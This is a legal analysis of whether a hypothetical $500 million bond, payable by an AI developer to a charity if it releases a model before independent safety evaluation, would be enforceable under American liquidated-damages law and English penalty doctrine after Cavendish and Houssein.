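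Even a careful estimate may not be enough if the bonded work turns out to be unnecessary. In *Westchester Fire Insurance v. City of Brooksville* (2010), a Florida city claimed $5.3 million under two bonds for roads, water pipes and sewers on a housing development. An engineer had estimated the cost, with a 25 percent margin on top. The developer went bankrupt before building any houses, so the work was no longer needed. Judge Merryday reasoned that the city had suffered no damage because it had spent nothing, had no duty to do the work and had no plans to do it soon.

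### City of Rye: a bond for a public purpose

The closest American precedent for a safety bond is probably Breitel's opinion for New York's highest court in *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974). Developers had finished six apartment buildings and planned six more. To get certificates of occupancy for the finished buildings, they had to give the city a $100,000 bond to ensure they would complete the rest. They agreed to pay $200 for each day after 1 April 1971 that the remaining buildings were unfinished, up to the amount of the bond. More than 500 days passed, enough to reach the full $100,000, and the city sued for it.

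The city said the delay harmed it because its inspectors would have to spend more time on the project, it would lose tax revenue, and the site would continue to violate the zoning rules. Those rules limited the average height of the complex to 30 feet, and the developers had built the taller buildings first.

Breitel called this harm "minimal, speculative, or simply not cognizable". He thought the extra inspections and lost taxes would probably amount to little, and the city had produced no evidence about either. The city's most serious disappointments were "not pecuniary in nature and therefore not measurable in monetary damages". The bond was a penalty because neither the daily rate nor the total was reasonably related to the financial harm the city was likely to suffer.

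Breitel also worried that if cities could demand large penal bonds whenever they liked, some would do so arbitrarily. A finished building is useless without a certificate of occupancy, so a developer is in no position to bargain with the officials who issue it. Breitel thought the legislature should decide when to allow such bonds. He cited *Clark v. Barnard* and had no doubt that a court would uphold a penalty that a statute authorized, but the city conceded that no statute authorized its bond.

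The city lost only its motion for judgment without a trial. The court suggested that the developers might have been entitled to have the whole case dismissed, but they had not appealed on that point. The dissenting judges in the lower court would have let a city demand a substantial bond as part of its ordinary zoning work.

The charity's position is uncomfortably similar. Like the city, it wants a promise kept for the sake of the public, has no statute behind it, and mainly stands to suffer a disappointment that isn't financial. In some respects its case is weaker:

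- The city could at least point to some possible cost in taxes and inspectors' time. The charity has nothing comparable.
- The city's sum grew with the delay. At $200 a day, a three-week delay would have cost the developers $4,200. The AI developer loses $500 million for three weeks, or about $24 million a day.

The charity's case is stronger than the city's in Rye in two ways. The AI developer chose to release early, whereas the builders in Rye had apparently run out of financing when the mortgage market dried up. The charity also has no power over the developer, which offered the bond freely and with good legal advice. A New York judge might therefore be less worried about abuse. Still, Breitel applied the ordinary contract test before he considered abuse, and the $500 million fails that test for the same reason the $100,000 did.

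The decision is almost the reverse of *Peachy v Duke of Somerset*, in which Lord Macclesfield refused to relieve a tenant who had forfeited his land, because money could not compensate for the breach. Breitel treated the fact that money could not measure the city's disappointment as a reason not to enforce the sum.

### Priebe: a breach that could not hurt

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a harmless breach of an inspection requirement in *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947). A company had agreed to supply dried eggs for wartime shipment to England and Russia. It had to have the eggs inspected and ready by 18 May 1942, and the government could then call for delivery at any time in the next ten days. The inspection certificates were not ready until 22 May, but the government first asked for eggs on 26 May, and the company delivered on time. Officials later noticed the dates on the certificates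 and deducted 10 cents a pound.

Five of the nine justices held that the deduction was a penalty. Douglas, writing for them, accepted that agreed damages are useful where a loss is hard to measure, and that a court should judge them as of the date of the contract. But a separate clause already covered late delivery. The inspection clause made a difference only when the certificates were late and the eggs were not, and a late certificate on its own could not cause the government any loss. This was already certain when the parties signed. The clause was therefore only "an added spur to performance", which courts do not enforce.

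That phrase would fairly describe the safety bond, and the developer's lawyers will use it. But the facts differ somewhat, because the inspection in *Priebe* was late but still came before delivery. The equivalent in the example would be a report that arrived after an internal deadline but before the developer released the model. The developer instead released a model that nobody outside had examined, which is more like shipping uninspected eggs. When the parties signed, they could easily foresee that such a release might do serious damage. The charity can therefore distinguish *Priebe* if the judge is willing to count damage to people other than the charity.

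The two dissenting opinions help the charity to different degrees. Justice Black pointed out that ships and railway wagons were scarce, that every idle day could cause large but uncertain losses, and that the government was wise to "check and double check". The company had made the deal at arm's length and presumably set its price accordingly. A supporter of safety bonds could adopt most of this argument.

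Justice Frankfurter would also have enforced the clause, but only because of the war. He wrote that he would have had to find against the government if this were an ordinary commercial contract, because punishment is society's business and should not benefit individuals unless a legislature has let private people collect penalties on the public's behalf. Chief Justice Vinson joined him, so seven of the nine justices accepted that a clause like this would fail in an ordinary contract. Frankfurter's objection applies directly to a private charity asking for $500 million.

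### Does it matter that no loss followed?

Section 356(1) refers to "anticipated or actual" loss, but courts disagree about whether actual loss matters. Some judge the sum only by what the parties could expect when they signed (the "single look"), while others also consider what happened after the breach (the "second look"). If the parties reasonably expected a loss and none followed, the beneficiary may get the full sum in a single-look state and nothing in a second-look state.

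A leading single-look case is Van Oosterhout's opinion in *Southwest Engineering Company v. United States of America* (1965). A company was late finishing four construction jobs for the federal government, under contracts that set damages of $50 or $100 for each day of delay. Both sides formally agreed that the government had "suffered no actual damage on any project", but the federal appeals court still let it keep $8,300. Each side had taken a calculated risk, since the government could not have claimed more if the delay had cost it more.

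Massachusetts takes the same approach. In *Kelly v. Marx*, the buyers of a house failed to complete the purchase, and the sellers sold it to someone else at a higher price less than three weeks later. The Massachusetts Appeals Court ruled against the sellers in 1998 because they had lost nothing (*John E. Kelly & another vs. Steven A. Marx & another*). The state's highest court reversed that decision, and the sellers kept the whole deposit, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Kelly v. Marx*.

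The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court confirmed the rule in 2023 in *Cummings Properties, LLC v. Darryl C. Hines*. A tenant stopped paying rent soon after taking a five-year lease. The landlord found a new tenant a year after the first one left, but the court still ordered the first tenant's guarantor to pay $68,650.24, the rent remaining on the full five-year lease. The judges reasoned that parties agree on a sum to avoid arguing later about actual loss, and that a second look would force that argument anyway. They also put the burden of proof on whoever challenges the clause. Harvard Law School's *Rent acceleration clause deemed not to be a penalty in Massachusetts* (2024) notes that many other courts would not automatically treat the remaining rent as reasonable.

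The leading case on the other side is *Norwalk Door Closer Co. v. Eagle Lock & Screw Co* (1966), from Connecticut. Eagle had agreed to make door closers for Norwalk for seven years and to pay $100,000 if it pulled out. In 1960 it pulled out and sold its assets. The buyer's new subsidiary took over production in the same building with the same local managers, apparently on terms that suited Norwalk better. Norwalk lost no business or time.

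The court refused to award the $100,000, without deciding whether the clause was a penalty. Alcorn reasoned that if the loss the parties had in mind never occurs, the basis for their estimate disappears. He quoted a comment in the first Restatement that even an honest estimate is unenforceable if the breach causes no harm. Norwalk did not have to prove a loss to sue, but a court will not enforce the sum once the facts make it clear that there was no loss.

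Most courts seem to prefer the single look. Van Oosterhout thought in 1965 that the weight of authority favored it, and the Massachusetts judges quoted a leading treatise that calls it the more popular view. They listed a 2015 Connecticut case among those treating actual loss as immaterial, so *Norwalk* may no longer be a reliable guide to Connecticut law. But they listed exceptions too, including a 2014 decision in which New York's highest court sent a case back so that a judge could consider the actual damages.

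The two approaches are also less distinct than they sound. In a case that Van Oosterhout discussed, Judge Learned Hand agreed that the legal question was what the parties had expected, but he thought that what actually happened was relevant evidence of those expectations. His two colleagues disagreed. A developer in a single-look state could still follow Hand and offer the clean report as evidence that the parties never had much reason to fear a loss.

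### Delaware: Caruso and Teal Drones

Delaware's highest court applies the single-look test, at least in its general statements. Seitz's order in *Caruso v. Barton* (2025) concerned a doctor who had agreed to pay her employer, a medical practice, $100,000 if she competed with it within ten miles during the two years after she left. She left in May 2021 and joined a nearby hospital the next month. But the practice had sold its furniture and equipment 17 days before she left, and the parties disagreed about when it had stopped seeing patients. The trial judge held that the practice had no business left to protect, so the $100,000 was a penalty.

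The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in May 2025. It said judges should assess the sum "at the time of contracting and not at the time of breach", and that this sum was reasonable absent other factors. It sent the case back for the trial judge to determine when the practice had stopped seeing patients. The doctor owed the full $100,000 unless that was before she started her new job, in which case she had not competed and owed nothing. The court noted that the litigation had already cost more than the sum in dispute.

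This let the justices expressly leave open the harder question of whether agreed damages become a penalty when the employer "no longer has a financial interest to protect". The charity in the example never had a financial interest, so it will have great difficulty collecting if a court holds that an employer can't collect after its interest has gone. A ruling that the employer can collect would be of limited help to the charity, because the employer did have something to lose when it signed. *Caruso* is also somewhat unusual because a Delaware statute limits what doctors can owe for competing.

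In *Miller v. Macfarlane* (1922), the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that the holders of a $3,500 bond against competition could recover nothing. They had transferred the business to a company of their own before the competition began, so they no longer owned what the bond was meant to protect. The court had found no earlier case exactly on point.

A Delaware trial court has since stated the test in *In re Teal Drones-Autonodyne SLA Litigation* (2026). A drone maker had licensed software from Autonodyne and then issued a press release about the deal without permission. Autonodyne ended the contract three days later and demanded all the fees for the rest of the term, a minimum of $8.25 million. Judge Rennie wrote that such a sum is valid if the loss was hard to predict and the amount was either a reasonable estimate of the likely loss or reasonably proportionate to the actual loss. Under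 this test, a bad estimate can still be valid if the actual loss is large enough, and a small actual loss doesn't invalidate a reasonable estimate.

Autonodyne argued that the $8.25 million was reasonable because it had expected to earn at least that much from the contract. Rennie thought the argument might have merit but refused to decide before the parties had exchanged evidence. The charity could not make the same argument because it never expected any income from the developer.

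The dispute also shows how slow enforcement can be. Judges had held that the drone maker broke the contract, and Rennie found the payment clause unambiguous. But in March 2026, more than three and a half years after the press release, nobody knew whether the money was payable. A developer could expect a similar wait before any court released the $500 million to the charity.

### The $500 million under each version

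| Version of the test | What the judge compares with $500 million | Likely result for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| § 356(1), single look, as in *Southwest Engineering* and *Cummings* | The loss that the charity could expect when it signed | Probably nothing. The clean report shouldn't matter, but the charity expected no financial loss |
| § 356(1), second look, as in *Norwalk* | The expected loss and the loss that followed | Almost certainly nothing. The absence of any loss is enough to defeat the claim |
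| § 356(2), as in *Bignall* | The loss that the early release caused | Nothing, or a token sum such as one cent |
| New York, *City of Rye* | The probable financial harm to the charity | Almost certainly nothing without a statute |
| Delaware, *Caruso* and *Teal Drones* | A reasonable estimate of the likely loss, or the actual loss | Probably nothing, perhaps after a trial, with the question about financial interest still open |

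Whether a court takes one look or two therefore makes little difference to this bond. It would matter much more if the beneficiary stood to lose money from an early release. A single-look court could then award the full $500 million despite the clean report, while a second-look court could award nothing.

### Harm that is real but hard to price

The best argument for enforcement is that the developer's breach exposed people to a real risk, and that agreed damages exist for losses nobody can measure. Suppose the parties thought releasing an unexamined model had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $500 million. Nobody could prove either estimate in court, but nobody could prove the hotel owner's smaller loss from missed bookings either. It would be odd for a court to enforce a promise to finish a hotel on time but let a developer break a much more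 important promise without paying, just because the possible harm was too large and uncertain to prove.

Some authority favors enforcing the sum in a safety bond. Douglas wrote in *Priebe* that agreed damages are particularly useful when losses are "uncertain in nature or amount or are unmeasurable". In federal contracts, whoever challenges the sum carries an "exacting" burden, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions*. Under the single-look approach, which judges the sum as of signing, it would not matter that the model turned out to be safe, just as it did not matter in *Southwest Engineering* that the government lost nothing.

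The developer would reply that a loss can be hard to prove only if someone expected it. If the charity had expected to lose somewhere between $100 million and $900 million, a judge could accept $500 million as a fair guess. But the charity expected to lose nothing, because the trillion dollars of damage would fall on other people, so its own loss was not hard to estimate. *City of Rye* says that a court will not enforce the sum "if there were no anticipatable harm", and the court evidently meant financial harm to the city. The developer's reply is likely to succeed unless the charity can persuade a judge to count other people's losses.

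The charity could instead try to show that it suffered a loss of its own. The Restatement's general rule on damages, § 347, begins with "the loss in the value to him of the other party's performance", and an organization devoted to AI safety clearly values an independent evaluation. Open Casebook also reprints a 1983 Wisconsin case in which a speech therapist walked out on a school board, which had to hire a more experienced replacement for $1,026.64 a year more. The therapist argued that the board had lost nothing, because it got a better therapist for the extra money. The court disagreed. It looked to the bargain the board had made, and the board had neither expected nor wanted to pay for more experience.

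This is a respectable argument for some damages, but it would be hard to justify $500 million with it. Unlike the school board, the charity has not lost any money. A judge would also want evidence of how much the charity valued the evaluation, and the obvious evidence is what it gave up to get the promise. If it gave the developer nothing, or had an annual budget of $20 million, it could hardly say that three weeks' delay was worth $500 million to it. Section 356(1) also does not provide for reducing an excessive sum to a reasonable one. If the charity could have justified $20 million but asked for $500 million, it would lose the whole agreed sum and have to prove its damages in the ordinary way.

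## How English courts test the sum

In *Cavendish*, the UK Supreme Court told English judges to compare the sum with the beneficiary's interest in having the promise kept, rather than starting with the beneficiary's loss. That interest can be much larger than any loss a breach causes. A charity therefore has a real chance of collecting its $500 million in London, though it would almost certainly collect nothing in New York.

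Lords Neuberger and Sumption set out the test in paragraph 32. A clause is a penalty if it is a secondary obligation that burdens the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in enforcing the primary obligation. Under the promise draft, a judge would therefore have to identify the charity's interest in an evaluation before release and decide whether $500 million is out of all proportion to that interest.

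The clean report does not count against the charity, because English judges assess a clause as of the date the contract was signed. But they cannot reduce a penalty to a reasonable figure, so if $500 million is too much, the charity gets effectively nothing.

### What counts as a legitimate interest

For a century, lawyers relied on four tests that Lord Dunedin proposed in *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre v New Garage* (1915):

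- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that anyone could conceivably prove.
- A sum is a penalty if the breach is only a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the debt.
- A court presumes that a sum is a penalty if it is payable on several events of varying seriousness.
- A sum is not a penalty merely because the parties could not estimate the loss precisely.

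The charity would lose if a court compared the sum with its provable loss, much as it would in America. But the judges in *Cavendish* thought that later courts had wrongly treated these tests as a code. The judges still expected the tests to work for a "straightforward damages clause", where the beneficiary usually wants only compensation. In other contracts, the beneficiary may want the promise kept for a good reason that compensation would not satisfy. The judges traced this idea back to *Peachy v Duke of Somerset*, so the charity can once again rely on that case.

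The judges also compared the penalty rule with court orders to perform a contract. A court will make such an order only if the claimant has an interest in performance that goes beyond money, and the same kind of interest can justify a sum that exceeds the loss. If the charity could persuade a judge to forbid an early release, it would have shown most of what it needs to establish a legitimate interest in the bonded sum.

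It is less clear whether the interest has to be commercial. Lord Mance, in a separate opinion, wrote of a "legitimate business interest", and a charity has no business in the ordinary sense. But Lords Neuberger and Sumption did not limit their test to business interests, and they quoted a 1962 speech in which Lord Reid referred to a legitimate interest "financial or otherwise".

### Deterrence and punishment

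Before 2015, a beneficiary had to explain away any sign that a clause was meant to deter. The judge in *Lordsvale* upheld the higher default interest because its main purpose was not deterrence. Lords Neuberger and Sumption doubted that reasoning. In their view, a deterrent is one way to influence a party's conduct, no different in principle from an inducement. They considered it acceptable if the beneficiary has a legitimate interest in influencing that conduct which a right to damages would not satisfy.

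A beneficiary, however, has no proper interest in "simply punishing the defaulter". The charity therefore needs another reason to want the evaluation, and the sum has to be in some proportion to that reason. Judges normally infer a clause's purpose from its effect, and the answer cannot depend on evidence of what the parties actually intended. Neither an email from the charity's director saying that the bond ought to hurt nor a sentence in the contract declaring that the sum is not a penalty would decide the case.

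For a drafter, the main difference from the American cases is that an English judge can enforce a safety bond even while accepting that it is there to encourage performance. The clause in *Priebe* failed because that was its only function.

### Well-advised parties of equal strength

When properly advised parties with comparable bargaining power have negotiated a contract, English judges start from a "strong initial presumption" that the parties are the best judges of what is legitimate. The developer in the example would find it hard to rebut this presumption, especially as it knew more about its models than anyone else. If either party had less bargaining power, it was the charity, but the developer is the one challenging the sum.

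The rule still applies despite the presumption. Lords Neuberger and Sumption also quoted a 1936 judgment in which Lord Wright said that the question is the same whether a millionaire or a poor man has agreed to pay. The charity therefore can't defend the $500 million sum just by saying that the developer can afford it.

### Four sums that courts enforced without much loss

English judges had been enforcing sums well above the provable loss long before *Cavendish*, usually without admitting that they were doing anything unusual.

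#### Warships and tyres

In *Clydebank* (1904), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, Spain had ordered warships from a shipbuilder who agreed to pay £500 a week for each one that was late. Spain recovered the money. Lord Halsbury said that a court should interfere only if a sum was "unconscionable and extravagant", but he refused to give an abstract rule for deciding when it was. Lord Robertson asked whether Spain had "no interest to protect by that clause", or an interest plainly out of scale with the sum, and thought it obvious that neither was true.

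This leading case helps the charity because it rests on an interest that is not commercial. Spain wanted the ships for its defence, not to earn money. But Spain was paying for the ships and would own them, whereas the charity is not buying the model.

In the 1915 case, the tyre maker Dunlop had supplied a garage that promised not to sell below Dunlop's list prices and agreed to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube it sold in breach. If the garage sold one tube a shilling below the list price, it would owe £5, a hundred times the discount. Dunlop lost nothing directly on such a sale, because it had already been paid and the garage bore the discount.

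The House of Lords enforced the £5 anyway. Lord Atkinson explained that Dunlop had to consider its trade as a whole. One cheap tube did little harm, but if dealers started undercutting one another, the whole distribution system could fall apart. The garage owed £5 even for offering a tube below list price without selling it, which showed him that the parties had the wider harm in mind. On its face, the UK Supreme Court observed, the clause failed all but the last of Lord Dunedin's own tests. (Fixing resale prices in this way would now be illegal, but that does not affect the reasoning about penalties.)

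A charity could adapt Lord Atkinson's argument if it held similar bonds from several developers. One early release might do no harm, but if it went unpunished, the other developers would have less reason to wait for their own reports. A charity with a single bond has no wider set of bonds to protect.

#### An £85 parking charge

The Supreme Court decided *ParkingEye v Beavis* together with *Cavendish*. ParkingEye managed a car park at a shopping centre in Chelmsford for the pension fund that owned the site. About 20 large signs told drivers that they could stay free for two hours and that anyone who broke the rules would owe £85. Mr Beavis stayed for two hours and 56 minutes and refused to pay.

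ParkingEye conceded that the £85 was not an estimate of loss. The overstay cost it nothing and even earned it money, because all its revenue came from these charges. Both sides agreed that the main purpose of the charge was to deter people from overstaying. The charity is in a very similar position, because it too lost nothing from the breach and the sum payable to it was meant to deter.

The judges nevertheless found a legitimate interest in charging. The shops needed a steady turnover of parking spaces for their customers, the pension fund needed to offer its tenants usable parking, and ParkingEye needed income to run the scheme. The Consumers' Association argued that only ParkingEye's interest should count, because ParkingEye was the party to the contract. Lords Neuberger and Sumption rejected that argument and took the landowner's interest into account, though they thought ParkingEye's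 own interest was enough.

They then considered the amount. ParkingEye could not charge "whatever it liked", but £85 was not far from what public bodies charged. Government guidelines for council parking penalties outside London set £50 or £70, depending on the offence, and the trade association's code required members to justify any charge above £100. Many drivers also used the car park knowing about the charge, which was some evidence that it was reasonable.

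Mr Beavis complained that a driver who was one minute late would owe the same £85. The judges rejected this complaint because the charge was meant to make people leave on time, which a driver could easily do: "All that he needed was a watch." The charity could make a similar point against a developer that released a model three weeks early and objects to paying a flat $500 million.

Six of the seven judges upheld the charge. Lord Toulson dissented because he found that it breached consumer-protection regulations, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015). Those regulations would not protect an AI developer.

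#### The advertising business

The sums in *Cavendish* itself were much larger. Mr Makdessi had helped build the biggest advertising and marketing group in the Middle East. In 2008 he and a partner sold 47.4 percent of it for up to $147.5 million. Of that, $65.5 million was payable whatever happened, and the rest depended on later profits. If a seller broke his promise not to compete, he lost his share of the later payments, and the buyer could also make him sell his remaining shares at a price that left out goodwill (the value of the firm's reputation and client relationships).

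Mr Makdessi kept helping a competitor without pay, so he stood to lose up to $44.2 million in deferred payments alone. The group's holding company had accepted $500,000 to settle its own claim against him, and the buyer had no recoverable loss of its own. The Court of Appeal struck out both clauses as penalties, but the Supreme Court restored them.

The clauses strictly fell outside the penalty rule because they set the price. But Lords Neuberger and Sumption explained why the buyer had a legitimate interest. The group's assets were worth about $70 million, but the price implied a value of more than $300 million, and most of the difference was goodwill that depended on the sellers' loyalty. Once the buyer could not trust a seller, the business was worth less, even if nobody could trace a lost client to a particular breach. The judges refused to work out how much less, because two experienced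 sides with expert lawyers had spent six months negotiating the terms.

The possible loss of $44.2 million was about 88 times the $500,000 settlement. An American judge comparing the sum with the loss would find that ratio alarming, but the English judges considered it irrelevant. The charity should be careful with this precedent because Mr Makdessi lost part of a price he had not yet earned, whereas the developer would lose its own money.

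### Houssein v London Credit

The most thorough recent application of the test concerns a short-term property loan. In August 2020 London Credit lent £1.881 million for a year at 1 percent interest a month to a company owned by Mr and Mrs Houssein. On default the rate rose to 4 percent a month, compounded monthly, or about 60 percent a year. The company repaid £1.2 million early but still owed about £630,000 when the year ended.

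Missing a payment was only one of the defaults that triggered the higher rate. The rate also applied if the family lived in one of the mortgaged houses, if the company left a £20,000 court judgment unpaid for more than three working days, or if somebody merely threatened to sue the company.

At the trial in 2023, Richard Farnhill, a deputy High Court judge, held that the 4 percent rate was a penalty. The lender's standard rate already covered the family's credit history, similar lenders usually charged 3 percent on default, and the same rate applied to every breach, however minor. He did not believe the rate protected any legitimate interest.

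The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Nuray Houssein & Ors v London Credit Limited & Anor* (2024). Lady Justice Asplin found that the judge had asked what the lender was trying to achieve, when he should have assessed the clause objectively. A lender inevitably has a legitimate interest in being repaid on time. The judge had also never decided the crucial issue of whether the rate was extortionate, so the court sent that issue back to him.

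Farnhill reached the opposite conclusion in the High Court's *Nuray Houssein & Ors v London Credit Limited & Anor* (2025). He identified five interests of the lender: being repaid, having accurate information about the borrower, keeping the security intact, keeping the family out of the mortgaged home, and preserving the borrower's ability to pay. The default rate of 4 percent a month was plainly above the usual market range of 2 to 3 percent, but Farnhill found it "high, not extortionate", given how strong the lender's interests were.

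He also applied the presumption for well-advised parties, although the family had been in a hurry to replace an expiring loan. They had experience, a solicitor and a broker, and the lender had not caused the rush. By October 2025, about £3.8 million in interest had built up on the unpaid £630,000. Farnhill gave this little weight, because even at 3 percent the interest would have been nearly £3.1 million, and a borrower can't turn a rate into a penalty by delaying repayment. A court would probably also give little weight to a developer's hurry if it accepted a bond in a rush before a product launch.

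The Court of Appeal dismissed the family's second appeal on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Default interest rate remains in lender's legitimate interests* (2026), the appeal judges said they would rarely disturb a trial judge's assessment and found this one "rationally supportable". HFW's *English Court of Appeal upholds 4% monthly default interest* notes that the court upheld the rate despite expert evidence placing it at the upper end of market practice.

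That result is now final. The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on 2 November 2026 because the application raised no point of law that was arguable or of general public importance (*Houssein and others (Appellants) v London Credit Limited and another (Respondents)*, 2026).

### One sum for several breaches

In his 2025 judgment, Farnhill reasoned that a penalty clause is unenforceable for all purposes, and that a court judges it as of signing, when nobody knows which promise the other side will break. The lender therefore had to justify 4 percent for an unpaid judgment owed to a third party as well as for failure to repay the loan. By the same reasoning, if the sum in a safety bond were extortionate for any breach it covers, the beneficiary would be unable to collect it for the others either.

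It did so, but with difficulty. The company's best hope of repaying the loan was to borrow elsewhere, and any further damage to its credit record could have deterred a new lender. After hearing new evidence, Farnhill accepted that a default that had looked minor was serious for this borrower.

Other judges may not take the same strict view. Hill Dickinson records no ruling on the point in the 2026 appeal, and when the Supreme Court refuses permission to appeal, it does not endorse everything the lower courts said. Lord Dunedin's version was only a presumption. Still, the strict view would be dangerous for a safety bond, because its drafters may be tempted to attach it to a whole safety policy.

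Suppose the $500 million were payable both for an early release and for filing a quarterly safety report late. A judge is unlikely to think a late report worth $500 million, and on Farnhill's reasoning the charity would collect nothing for the early release either. In *Court of Appeal Provides Comfort to Lenders on Default Interest Clauses*, the law firm Cooley criticised the 2024 decision for not dealing with such blanket clauses, and advised parties to set different sums for different types of breach. The charity could reserve the $500 million for releasing a model without a report, and set perhaps $100,000 for a late quarterly report in a separate clause.

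The bond in the running example covers only one promise, which makes the sum easier to defend. But the sum is the same however early the release and however far the model is beyond the threshold. *ParkingEye* suggests that a court can accept a flat sum if the beneficiary's aim is to stop the conduct altogether, but $500 million is harder to defend than the £85 charge in that case.

### Does the charity have a legitimate interest?

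The developer would first argue that the bond is a straightforward damages clause. Lord Hodge said in *Cavendish* that a clause fixing damages is a penalty if there is an extravagant gap between the sum and the highest damages that could possibly follow from the breach. The charity's own damages could only ever have been trivial, so on this view the bond is an unenforceable penalty.

In *ParkingEye*, the £85 charge was simply a sum of money payable on breach, and the operator might at most have recovered a little for trespass. The judges still asked what interest the operator had in enforcing the rule that Mr Beavis broke. If they had only compared the charge with the highest possible damages, he would have won.

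The charity would then have to show what its interest was. Whether it may rely on the public's safety, as opposed to something of its own, is a separate difficulty. Assuming that it may, several kinds of evidence would help:

- Its governing documents and earlier work, if they show that it was already promoting independent evaluation before anyone offered it $500 million.
- The contract itself. Lords Neuberger and Sumption said that the validity of a clause can't normally depend on facts outside the contract unless both parties knew or could reasonably have known them. The parties should therefore write down why they chose the threshold and what the evaluator is looking for.
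- The developer's own documents from before signing. If its safety policy said that models above the threshold might help someone build a weapon, it can hardly tell a judge that nobody had a reason to want them examined.
- Evidence from evaluators that outside testing finds dangers that developers miss, and that a developer can't reliably undo a release once a danger comes to light.

This evidence should concern what the parties knew when they signed. A discovery made after the release would help the charity little, just as the clean report helps the developer little.

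*Houssein* offers some support for recognising an interest in avoiding an unlikely disaster. London Credit was not licensed to lend to individuals against their own homes, and doing so could in extreme cases have led to unlimited fines or two years in prison. Farnhill found that the lender had a strong interest in the rule against living in the property because the consequences could be catastrophic, even though it had made the loan to a company partly to avoid them. An AI charity could argue that a small chance of a much worse catastrophe deserves at least as much weight. The developer would reply that the lender was protecting itself, unlike a charity trying to protect other people.

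### When does $500 million become extravagant?

Even a very strong interest does not justify every sum. Judges measure extravagance "by reference to some norm", and the leading cases usually had one, such as council parking charges or other lenders' default rates. A safety bond has no market rate, so the developer would probably point to California's far lower maximum penalty. The charity would answer that a fine too small to influence a large developer is a poor measure of what waiting is worth.

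It is more useful to compare the sum with what the developer stood to gain by breaking its promise. In *ParkingEye*, the judges saw no reason to think that £85 was more than it took to make drivers leave on time. They were applying the consumer regulations rather than the penalty test, but they said that the same considerations supported both conclusions. If a charity may legitimately try to make a developer wait, it should be able to ask for a sum large enough to achieve that.

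If the parties expected when they signed that a three-week head start could earn the developer $300 million, the $500 million bond would be less than twice the expected gain, and a much smaller bond might not have deterred the developer. If they expected a gain of only $10 million, the bond would be 50 times that amount, and the charity would struggle to explain most of it except as punishment. No English case sets a permitted ratio, so neither result is certain, but the bond probably becomes extravagant at some expected gain between those two figures.

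Other facts could move that point:

- The danger. A judge is more likely to accept a large margin if models above the threshold could plausibly kill many people than if they might give bad financial advice.
- The developer's control over compliance. Mr Beavis could leave whenever he liked, but a developer can't make an evaluator write faster. If the evaluator could sit on its report for a year, the same sum would look much harsher, so the contract should give the evaluator a deadline.
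- Room for honest mistakes. ParkingEye's trade code required a grace period, and the company let drivers appeal. A bond that takes $500 million for a clerical error about the date of a report would be harder to defend.

In the example, a judge who allowed the charity to speak for the public would probably accept that it had a legitimate interest. Whether the judge would accept the amount is less certain, and could easily depend on a few internal forecasts of what an early release was worth.

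### Is the test too vague?

A developer's lawyer might object that "legitimate interest" is too vague to make outcomes predictable. Lord Toulson more or less conceded in *Cavendish* that no abstract rule can define what is extravagant, because it depends on the facts of each case. The *Houssein* litigation seems to support the objection. The same judge held in 2023 that a clause was a penalty and in 2025 that the same clause was not, and the family's lawsuit lasted from April 2021 until November 2026.

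*Houssein* is also hard to reconcile with *Ahuja Investments v Victorygame* (2021). Both lenders quadrupled the interest rate on default, from 3 percent a month to 12 in *Ahuja* and from 1 percent to 4 in *Houssein*. The courts struck out the clause in *Ahuja* as obviously extravagant but upheld the one in *Houssein*.

These results are less arbitrary than they look. The first *Houssein* judgment was overturned because the judge had not asked the right questions, which is little evidence of whether those questions have predictable answers. In *Ahuja* the default rate compounded to about 290 percent a year, and the judge had no evidence of what other lenders charged. He said that he would accept roughly a doubling of the rate without evidence but would expect a lender to justify anything more. The lender in *Houssein* had market evidence. A lawyer can therefore be fairly confident in advising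 a lender that a default rate somewhat above the market will usually survive, and that one several times the market rate with no explanation will not.

The objection is stronger for safety bonds because there is no market rate to guide the judge. The judge has to weigh a sum against the value of an evaluation, and two sensible judges could disagree by a factor of ten. An appeal may not help, since the 2026 decision in *Houssein* shows how reluctant appeal judges are to substitute their own view. The older test, which compared the sum with the loss, was easier to apply, but the charity could have predicted that it would lose under that test.

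## Who should receive the money?

An American judge compares the bonded sum with the beneficiary's loss, and an English judge compares it with the beneficiary's interest in having the promise kept, so naming a different beneficiary can change the result even if the promise and the sum stay the same. But an unsafe AI model mainly endangers the public, who are not the beneficiary. Choosing a beneficiary is difficult because a charity may care a great deal about an early release without losing any money, while the companies that could lose money from one often stand to gain from it too.

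The mismatch causes the most trouble in the US, where contract law, according to the law firm Weil, aims to compensate the innocent party rather than force performance. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California’s Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* describes a borrower who had agreed to a fixed judgment against him if he broke a settlement, and waived his right to challenge it. The California court threw out the judgment because it bore no rational relationship to the damages the lender itself would suffer. It also refused to enforce the waiver, so under California law a charity could not solve the problem by having the developer promise not to object.

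### Who is entitled to sue

In English law a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, called consideration, or if the promisor makes it in a deed, a formal document signed before a witness. The charity in the running example gives the developer nothing, so it needs a deed. A deed makes the promise binding but, as with the old penal bonds, does not protect the sum from the penalty rule. English courts also traditionally refuse to order someone to perform a promise, even one in a deed, if the recipient gave nothing for it, so the charity would lose its chance to stop a release in advance.

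The charity would therefore do better to provide something real, for instance by paying the evaluator's bill. It doesn't have to own anything the developer wants. In the UK Supreme Court's *ParkingEye* decision, Lord Mance found consideration on both sides of the parking contract although the company neither owned nor possessed the car park. The company gave drivers permission to park, and they promised to obey its rules.

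Many American states have abolished the special effect of sealed documents, so consideration matters even more there. Under the Restatement, a pledge to a charity is binding without consideration, but not every state follows that rule, and money lost for breaking a promise is not much like a donation.

Alternatively, the contract can be between the developer and the evaluator, without the charity as a party. Suppose the evaluator promises a report within six weeks, and the developer promises to wait for the report and to pay the charity $500 million if it doesn't wait. The evaluator's promise is good consideration for the developer's promises, and the textbook writer Chen-Wishart notes that a third party suing under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 doesn't have to provide any consideration of its own.

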